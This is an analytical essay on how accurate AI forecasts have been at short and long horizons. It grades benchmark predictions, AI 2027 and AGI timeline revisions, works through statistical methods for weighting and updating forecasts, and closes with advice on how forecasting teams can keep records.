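Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his schedule. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year before that. He did better on the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most forecasters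 expected three hours by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April. Todd expected six hours, which seemed on track in October.

A longer horizon doesn't explain the FrontierMath error. The 2025 survey's median forecast was 40% for the end of 2025. More than six months later, Todd forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. The earlier forecasters correctly expected faster progress. Todd gives two reasons for his error. He didn't know whether the 2024 speedup in AI progress would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new. He also didn't fully appreciate that, early on, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

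Todd wrote in October, before the forecasts for the end of 2026 were due, which biases the comparison toward finding forecasts too low. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast can be shown to be too low before its deadline, but not too high. Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 might prove too high, but this wasn't yet known in October. However, the conclusion doesn't depend only on early grading. By the end of 2025, AI had already passed his 2026 forecasts on both benchmarks, and about 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted, compared with the 4% that most forecasters had expected for that date.

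Grading famous predictions gives nearly the opposite impression. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) follows 12 of the best-known public predictions about AI, five of which had been settled by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four named dates that were too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions usually become famous for being bold, so a list of famous ones will contain more that were too early than the answers from a panel whose members are all asked the same question.

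### Three years ahead

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks, the dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

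Superforecasters and experts seem to have differed on AI. The Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site and so a weak source, reports that superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to the AI advances that later occurred, while experts gave 24.6%.

Neither number shows a bias by itself. A forecaster who gives each of ten outcomes a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated if one of them happens, but her average for the outcomes that happened is still only 10%. The gap between the groups is more informative, because both were asked about the same advances. But the measure leaves out advances that didn't happen, so a group that expected too much of everything would also score well. The result agrees with Todd's finding that superforecasters expected less than experts, and it comes from forecasts made three years earlier.

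Metaculus has scored its own AI questions without sorting them by horizon. On 64 yes-or-no questions, its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A perfectly calibrated community would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the probabilities were close to 50%. On 88 questions about quantities or dates, the community's continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, better than the 0.172 for treating every allowed answer as equally likely. The community clearly knew something about AI, but without separate scores for each horizon, we can't tell whether it knew less about the more distant future.

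### One forecast a year for five years

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay describing how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. Because one author wrote all the yearly sections at the same time and about the same subject, they differ in little besides forecast horizon.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades the first three years.

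| Year described | Predictions | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| 2023 | 10 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2024 | 16 | 44% | 25% | 31% |

Kokotajlo's accuracy fell steadily from 2022 to 2024, as one would expect. With so few predictions, though, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about one time in nine, even if he were equally accurate in both years. The grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Each section also continued the story from the one before, so one error about 2023 could make several predictions for 2024 wrong.

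Kokotajlo's errors went in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as his essay had forecast, and that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. Both events came early by a large part of the forecast horizon. But new chip factories took longer than he expected.

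There is no count for the last two years of the essay's forecasts, but Collier (2026) reviewed them with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo was right that AI agents able to use a computer would appear in 2025 and that AI assistants would take off in 2026. He was wrong about how agents would be developed, because he expected companies to train language models on games like Diplomacy. He was also largely wrong that AI propaganda would help split the internet into separate political camps by 2026. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and the real number is over a billion.

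The successes at four and five years were mainly about what the technology would do, and the failures mainly about how governments, companies and voters would respond. The grader of the first three years also had the impression that technical predictions held up better than social ones. The essay's later sections cover politics more, so some of the decline in accuracy from 2022 to 2024 may reflect subject matter rather than the longer horizon.

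### How fast "AI 2027" is coming true

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of that year. Its authors considered this the single most likely path, but its timeline was earlier than their median forecasts, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of these capabilities arriving.

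*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the pace of AI progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65 in February 2026, though a different way of averaging gave 0.75 or 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 0.75 in July after more data came in.

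A constant pace has a simple consequence for date errors. If the scenario puts an event $\tau$ years after its publication, and reality moves at pace $p$, the signed date error is

$$\tau\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

If events unfold at 0.65 times the forecast pace, an event forecast for one year ahead arrives about half a year late, and one forecast for two years ahead arrives about 1.1 years late. The error in years grows with the horizon but remains 54% of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo used this reasoning to move the scenario's final year from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also noted that growth in computing power and staff might slow, which would delay it further.

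The average pace combines very different results. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October rather than June, but its revenue rate at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 0.65 figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, and that by the scenario authors' own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of what they had predicted. The objection is fair because that speed-up drives the rest of the scenario.

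In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their largest error was still about public concern, which hadn't risen at all on the survey they had chosen. The scenario's account of early 2026, which is about coding, fitted well, but its account of mid-2026 fitted worse because China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as it described. The update drops old benchmark predictions from the comparison, so the higher pace partly reflects a different set of measures.

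By November the estimate of AI's effect on research had reversed. METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, but it had clearly been risky to assume a constant pace.

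Another set of predictions of similar age comes from the essay "Situational Awareness" (2024), which predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main claims. Three were on track, four were still open or too early to grade, and one was wrong, the claim that freely available models would fade.

### Capabilities, money and the wider economy

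These records don't support a single claim that people expect too much or too little of AI.

Whether forecasts of AI capabilities were too fast or too slow depended on the forecaster and the date. The 2025 survey was about right on average, "AI 2027" was too fast on most measures, and the newer panel was far too slow on mathematics, which produced the largest error. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. That makes the date error about −28 years at a horizon of about 30 years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027.

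Because of censoring, the first date errors from any set of 30-year forecasts will be large and negative, so such an error doesn't prove that long-range forecasts are too pessimistic. A fairer test would compare the number of the survey's milestones that arrived by the end of 2026 with the number the researchers expected by then.

Revenue is the only quantity that forecasters consistently underestimated. The survey's median was about half the true figure after one year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd found that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even "AI 2027" underestimated revenue, and its error grew with the horizon. Its figure for the leading company was about 10% too low after eight months. Its figure for 17 months was $38 billion, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then, about 70% more than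 forecast.

Adoption was also slightly higher than forecast, both by Kokotajlo in his essay and by the panel for AI-assisted work. None of this fits the claim in Amara's law that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run. Effects on the whole economy have been small, as most forecasters expected. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and Kokotajlo forecast no GDP growth from AI by 2026. These forecasts were right but easy to make, since few technologies have changed national output within five years.

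The same forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Epoch AI suggests that they had poorer data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. That could explain why the errors were large, but not why they went in opposite directions.

### The revision test

Nobody can yet calculate the date error of a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035, but revisions to such forecasts already provide evidence about bias.

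Let $T$ be the year in which AGI arrives and $I_t$ everything a forecaster knows at time $t$. Her expected arrival year is $M_t = E[T \mid I_t]$. If she uses all her information, then

$$E[M_{t+1} - M_t \mid I_t] = 0$$

A forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind. If she expects to name an earlier date next year, she already has a reason to name one now. The same rule applies to her probability for a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040. Her revisions can be large, but the average of many should be close to zero. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that she started with a bias or reacts too slowly to news.

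Even a perfect forecaster can keep pushing back her expected date for an event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, so she expects it in year 10. If it doesn't happen in year 1, which is 90% likely, her expected wait is still ten years, and her expected date becomes year 11. If it does happen, the date moves nine years earlier. The average revision is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, as the rule requires. But until the event happens, we see only the moves to later dates.

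Most published forecasts also give the median instead of the average, and the rule doesn't hold exactly for medians. In this example, the median is year 7. It has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving six years earlier, so on average it moves 0.3 years later, even though the forecaster makes no mistake.

Forecast dates for AGI should move later as time passes without it, so a move to a later date is weak evidence that the original forecast was too optimistic. A move to an earlier date is better evidence that the original forecast was too pessimistic.

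### How arrival forecasts have moved

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will match human workers have moved earlier. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2061. In similar surveys, that date moved about a year earlier in 2022, to about 2060, and another 13 years earlier in 2023, to 2047. These are only two revisions, and the respondents were not the same people each time. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, the date was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task.

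Members of Samotsvety, a team of highly ranked forecasters, had given a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. They raised both estimates in January 2023 (Samotsvety, 2023).

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, a well-known long-range forecast, estimated when computers would have enough power to train human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a 2023 update, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, also moved the median earlier, from 2053 to 2043, and that even 2043 now seems rather late.

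Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have the longest individual records. The table shows their median forecasts for the year AGI arrives, taken from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Some early entries are rough, such as Kokotajlo's median of 2070, which is inferred from a 30% chance by 2040.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
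|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

Lifland's median moved earlier at every step from 2021 to April 2025, by 29 years in total. The test treats this pattern as a sign of bias, and his explanation supports that reading. In 2021 he assumed that people interested in AI tend to expect it too soon, and in 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

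Kokotajlo followed the same news, but his median was 2030 in November 2020 and the end of 2030 in January 2026, after dropping to 2027 in between. It had already moved earlier by 40 years between 2018 and 2020. Forecasters therefore didn't all move in one direction in response to the news of 2021 to 2025. Lifland moved a long way because he had started with a much later date.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) compares repeated AGI forecasts by prominent people. Most of the forecasts moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, those of Metaculus's crowd, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved later, and only Todd's moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, every forecast that changed moved earlier. The comparison mixes different definitions of AGI and rounds the forecasts to four dates, so the directions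 of the changes are more reliable than their sizes.

The same news can move a forecaster's near and distant probabilities in opposite directions, which a single median date would not show. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. He saw a reasonable case that the same year's steady trend should raise the probability by 2033, though he thought other evidence outweighed it.

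In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August they moved their forecasts slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers was then November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's was January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070.

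The change in November was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up research. In August, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

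This indicator forecast had a horizon of three months and failed badly. A short horizon didn't help much when the quantity being forecast was new, hard to measure and changing fast.

The 2026 revisions are also not quite comparable with earlier ones. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume AI development proceeds as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this, but any who had allowed for delays would have named an earlier date even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

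### How few independent cases there are

These records contain hundreds of forecasters and dozens of questions, but the forecasters' errors are closely related. Benchmark scores tend to rise together when a company releases a better model. Todd's errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro came from doubting that the faster trend would last, and so did the errors of many others on the panel. If that trend had stopped in 2025, most of these forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

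The forecasters overlap too. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay and led "AI 2027", then helped grade the scenario. The AI Futures Project and the AI Digest helped Epoch AI analyze the 2025 survey. Todd was on the panel and also compared its results.

Forecasters have moved their dates together three times since 2022: earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Because they read the same news and each other's forecasts, these moves count as roughly three observations under the revision test, however many people took part. Two of the three moves went the same way, but that was guaranteed because there are only two possible directions.

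There is even less evidence at longer horizons. The 2016 survey's task forecasts have been scored at six to seven years, and Kokotajlo's essay covers five years. Beyond ten years, most AI forecasts with known outcomes are old predictions of when a capability would arrive, like Simon's, and their dates were far too early. A few are recent forecasts whose dates were far too late, like the 2054 date for mathematics. The old forecasts could be graded because their dates had passed, and the recent ones because the event had already happened. Neither group is representative of the long-range forecasts that are still open.

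## How much weight short-range and long-range AI forecasts deserve

Having "short timelines" in AI means expecting AGI soon. This is easy to confuse with making short-range forecasts, which are about the near future, whatever they predict. In 1990, "AGI by 2030" was a long-range forecast because it looked 40 years ahead. Someone who writes in December 2026 that there will be no AGI in 2027 is making a short-range forecast, even if she has very long timelines.

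Short-range forecasts of AI benchmarks have a decent record, but Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey gives little reason to count that record in favour of early dates for AI surpassing human workers. Respondents who expected this by 2030 were no better at forecasting benchmarks than the rest.

People may expect AGI to arrive late because they expect low benchmark scores, or because they doubt that high scores mean AGI is close. Epoch AI sees this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Two people who differ in this way could predict the same benchmark scores for next year and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

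### Weighting forecasts by their past errors

If two people forecast the same thing, the one with the better record should count for more. Suppose both give a date for AGI, neither is biased, and their typical errors are $\sigma_1 = 2$ years and $\sigma_2 = 4$ years. If their errors are independent, the most accurate average gives the first forecaster a weight of

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

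which is 80%, with 20% for the second. The average has a typical error of 1.8 years, slightly better than the first forecaster alone.

The formula changes if the errors have a correlation $\rho$:

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the first forecaster gets all the weight. This happens if the second forecaster reads the first one's date and adds unrelated adjustments of her own. Her error is then the first forecaster's error plus extra noise, so her forecast adds no information.

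Shared errors also limit how accurate a large panel's average can be. Suppose 100 forecasters each have a typical error of 5 years, made up of a 4-year error they all share and a 3-year error of their own. Their average then has a typical error of $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2/100}$, or just over 4 years, and adding a thousand more forecasters would hardly reduce it. Someone who treated the forecasters as independent would expect the average to have a typical error of only half a year.

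AI forecasters probably share a lot of error. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that a question like whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may involve almost no chance, unlike a football match, so someone who understood AI and economics well enough could nearly know the answer now. If that is right, a long horizon doesn't have to add much random error. But no forecaster has that understanding, so averaging their forecasts won't supply it.

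The larger problem is that nobody knows the $\sigma$ for long-range AI forecasts, because so few have reached their target dates. Indicator forecasts have measured errors, but a forecast of next year's FrontierMath score can't be averaged with forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because it predicts a different quantity. Using it requires a model that relates FrontierMath scores to AGI's arrival date.

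### From an indicator to an arrival date

Forecasters usually link the indicator to the capability with a threshold. They choose the level of the indicator at which they think the capability will exist, then extrapolate the trend to that level.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated when AI would be able to do software tasks that would take a person a month. He thought AI research might start to speed up substantially once AI could do them with 80% reliability. If the length of task AI could manage kept doubling every 170 days, that would happen in 2029, but he wasn't very confident about extrapolating four years ahead.

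His figures imply that AI could then manage tasks of a little under half an hour, assuming a working month of about 167 hours. On his trend, the task length would have reached three hours around the end of 2026, as most of the forecasters Todd reviewed also expected. It reached three hours in April, so it had doubled about every three months.

How much this changes the 2029 date depends on the doubling time from here on. If it goes back to 170 days, AI reaches month-long tasks around the end of 2028, about eight months earlier than Greenblatt's figure. If it stays at three months, AI gets there in the autumn of 2027. No benchmark result from 2026 can settle whether the right threshold is a month of work or a year, and using a year would make the date 20 months later at the slower rate or about 10 months later at the faster one.

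The AI Futures Project had the same problem. It originally used task length to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called this a huge weakness because it was unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. The project added two other indicators, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, but each also needs a threshold.

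### How near-term results should change beliefs

A near-term result can favour one view of AGI over another without giving a date. Take two models. Under model A, AGI arrives early, and some indicator has a 60% chance of reaching a certain level this year. Under model B, AGI arrives late and the chance is 15%. If the indicator reaches the level, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

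$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{reached})}{P(B \mid \text{reached})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{0.60}{0.15}$$

Someone who gave A a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, should raise that to 57%, or odds of 4 to 3, if the indicator is met. If it falls short, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 to 0.85, and she should lower her estimate to 14%.

Suppose four indicators reach their levels, each with the same probabilities of 60% and 15%. Multiplying the odds by four for each indicator gives odds of 256 to 3, or a belief of 99%. That would be right only if the indicators were independent under each model, and AI benchmarks aren't. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying capability.

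Suppose, for example, that each year is either fast or slow for AI as a whole. Each indicator has a 90% chance of reaching its level in a fast year and a 10% chance in a slow one. If the chance of a fast year is 62.5% under A and 6.25% under B, each indicator's overall chance is still 60% under A and 15% under B.

| Indicators reached | Factor if independent | Belief in A | Factor if they share a fast or slow year | Belief in A |
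|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 57% | 4 | 57% |
| 2 | 16 | 84% | 8.5 | 74% |
| 3 | 64 | 96% | 9.8 | 77% |
| 4 | 256 | 99% | 10.0 | 77% |

Two indicators are nearly enough to show that the year was fast, so more of the same kind add little. Even a thousand benchmarks from that year can raise the odds of A over B by a factor of at most 10, because a fast year is only ten times as likely under A as under B. Further evidence has to come from another year or from a different kind of indicator.

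A loose link between indicator and arrival weakens the update as well. Model B lumps together people who expect slow benchmarks with people like Erdil, who think benchmarks are a poor guide. Suppose the second view gives the indicator a 50% chance:

| View | Chance of the indicator | Belief before | Belief after it is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI early | 60% | 25% | 41% |
| AGI late, benchmarks slow | 15% | 45% | 18% |
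| AGI late, benchmarks fast | 50% | 30% | 41% |

Belief in early AGI rises to 41% instead of 57%, and belief that AGI will come late despite fast benchmark progress also rises, from 30% to 41%. The result is mainly evidence against the view that benchmark progress would be slow. Something like this seems to have happened in the real debate, where few people now argue for late AGI by predicting low benchmark scores.

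Forecasters should choose these probabilities before they see the result, since almost any theory can seem to have predicted it afterwards. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set out such a test in April 2026. Its author said he would shorten his timelines substantially if AI was speeding up Anthropic's staff much more than he expected. He guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if the speed-up was much smaller than they thought. Evidence on this question came seven months later.

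### Extrapolating from the speed-up at Anthropic

The case for a very early date now depends heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks investigating and interviewed about 15 employees. The team is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change.

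Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies for the researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year, and the total doubles from two units to four without faster growth in computing, algorithms must now contribute three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so tripling output takes nine times as much work. Cotra is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI, so she puts the figure at four to nine times. Allowing for easy ideas running out sooner, she arrives at a speed-up of perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

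This is a reasonable argument, but it magnifies any error in the first number. If overall progress is $a$ times its old pace, the simple version of the calculation gives a researcher speed-up of $(2a - 1)^2$. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of $a$ runs from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. An estimate of 1.4 gives a speed-up of about 3 instead of 9, and the full range gives speed-ups from 1.4 to 23. Outsiders can't narrow this down much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

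Lifland and colleagues used the speed-up to estimate, by several methods, when AI will be able to replace the best human researchers. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, even if AI speeds up research no further. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but several of the methods use data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, those methods will all be wrong together, like the panel of 100.

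Lifland and colleagues also reran the AI Futures Project's own model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median was February 2027. A speed-up this large had been very unlikely under the model, so METR's estimate was also evidence against the model, and keeping only the few futures that fit doesn't account for that. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Their straight-line extrapolation deserves more weight than the filtered model because it only requires the present trend to continue for about a year, though it still relies on a guess about how good AI has to be.

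### The view that effects lag behind capabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts like these overlook the steps between AI gaining a capability and that capability affecting society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control.

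Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Their view therefore doesn't depend on slow progress on benchmarks. When many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told readers who had moved towards their position because of the disappointment that they might have misunderstood it. By the same logic, a very good model is little evidence against them. They belong in the bottom row of the last table.

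They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Lorica raises the same doubt about METR's finding, because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

In September 2026, Narayanan listed the steps from AI doing some research tasks to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. AI has to go from taking on tasks to automating them, automating whole processes, making progress faster, improving itself without people, and finally an explosion. He argues that no step guarantees the next. If each of the five transitions had an 80% chance, the chance of an explosion would be 33%. METR's finding suggests that progress has already become faster. If so, only two transitions are left, and the chance would be 64%. These probabilities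 are invented, but they show how someone can accept Narayanan's point and still have to change a long-range forecast a lot after a near-term result.

His best evidence comes from software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and, he thinks, release software only moderately faster. But AI revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, which is some evidence against the idea that models become useful long after they become impressive. Epoch AI makes the same point in response to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

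Narayanan and Kapoor mostly forecast AI's effects on society, while Lifland and colleagues mostly forecast what AI will be able to do in a laboratory. Both could therefore be right about 2027, and averaging their views would not produce a meaningful forecast of either.

### Surveys and base rates

Expert surveys don't rely on one group's model, but their large samples make them look more precise than they are, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the effect of question wording. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median predicted date by 69 years, far more than any sampling error.

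A question's wording can also make its answer easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents early results from its expert panel, whose members expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed. The experts estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a scenario of rapid progress had best matched events. Their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as if it were the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a critic objected. The two are different because, if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would all be certain that most of the panel would not choose it.

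Surveys are still useful for showing how far opinions differ, and a forecaster far from the median should be able to explain why. But AI researchers' recent forecasting errors on mathematics are a reason not to rely on their median date.

Base rates are a possible starting point. AI research began in 1956 and has not produced AGI in the 70 years since. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats the yearly chance as fixed but unknown, then gives a probability of $10/81$, or 12%, for the next ten years. One indicator with a Bayes factor of four would raise that to 36%.

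But the rule gives 1957 as much weight as 2026. Suppose we count research effort instead of years, and that effort doubles every five years. The next ten years would then contain three times as much effort as all of history so far, and the same rule would give a chance of about 75%. A base rate that can be 12% or 75%, depending on what we count, doesn't constrain forecasts very much. It mainly shows that a low starting probability has to be justified too.

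### Early dates are tested first

Many people take their base rate from failed predictions instead. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Visitors can filter the list by "falsified" or "open", but it has no category for predictions that came true, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

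Even a complete list of failed forecasts would be skewed toward early dates. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of it can fail only when its date passes. A forecast of AGI by 1978 has therefore failed already, but one for 2060 can't yet have failed, whether or not it is any better. Similarly, the researchers' 2054 date for mathematics couldn't be refuted until AI solved a famous open problem in 2026.

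We should weigh each outcome by the probability each forecaster gave it, instead of counting failed forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and another gives 10%. If it happens, the odds shift towards the first forecaster by a factor of seven. If it doesn't, they shift towards the second by a factor of three, because the second gave that outcome a 90% chance and the first gave it 30%. A year in which AI doesn't replace these researchers should therefore lower our confidence in early dates, but by less than seeing it happen would raise it.

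The November forecast for 2027 concerns a major AI capability but is only about a year ahead, so the poor record of predictions like Simon's is weak evidence about its accuracy. The good record of one-year benchmark forecasts is also weak evidence, because those forecasts started from a known score on a fixed scale, and there is no agreed scale for how close AI is to replacing researchers. A short horizon leaves less time for surprises, but it doesn't clarify what would count as replacing them.

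What the forecaster said also matters. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave 2027 as their most likely year for AGI, not their median. The most likely year can still have only a 20% chance, in which case the forecaster expected it to pass without AGI. The new forecast is easier to test, because Lifland and colleagues all think the researcher-replacing AI will probably arrive in 2027. But they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies impose one, what happens by the end of 2027 will not show who was right.

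## How a forecasting team can calibrate by horizon

A team that forecasts regularly can measure its own errors at each horizon and correct for them. Long-range forecasts take a long time to resolve, so the team has to start keeping records years before they become useful.

Two organisations have published reviews of their own forecasts. Prieto reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were due. Staff had judged only 743 true or false, while another 487 had yet to be judged and 115 were labelled "not assessed". Of the 743, 51% came true. If all 602 predictions without a verdict were false, the share of due predictions that came true would be 28%, and if all were true, it would be 73%. The real figure is probably much closer to 51%, but this many missing verdicts could hide or create almost any effect of horizon.

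GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts by the charity evaluator, 198 of which had results. Staff found that they and the groups they support were often too optimistic about timelines. Delays also meant that some forecasts couldn't be scored. For example, GiveWell gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it had too little new data to update the estimate. Forecasts about late projects are therefore especially likely to be missing from the results, and they are probably among the least accurate.

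### What to record

The table shows an invented record for one question. The team fills in everything on the day of the forecast.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | 1 March 2027 |
| Question | Has a fusion plant sold electricity to a public grid? |
| Check dates | 1 March 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2037 |
| Probabilities | 1%, 3%, 8% and 30% |
| Baseline (a constant 1% chance a year) | 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% |
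| Subject | Energy, first commercial use |
| Can the answer be known early? | Only a yes |
| Grader | A colleague who made no forecast |

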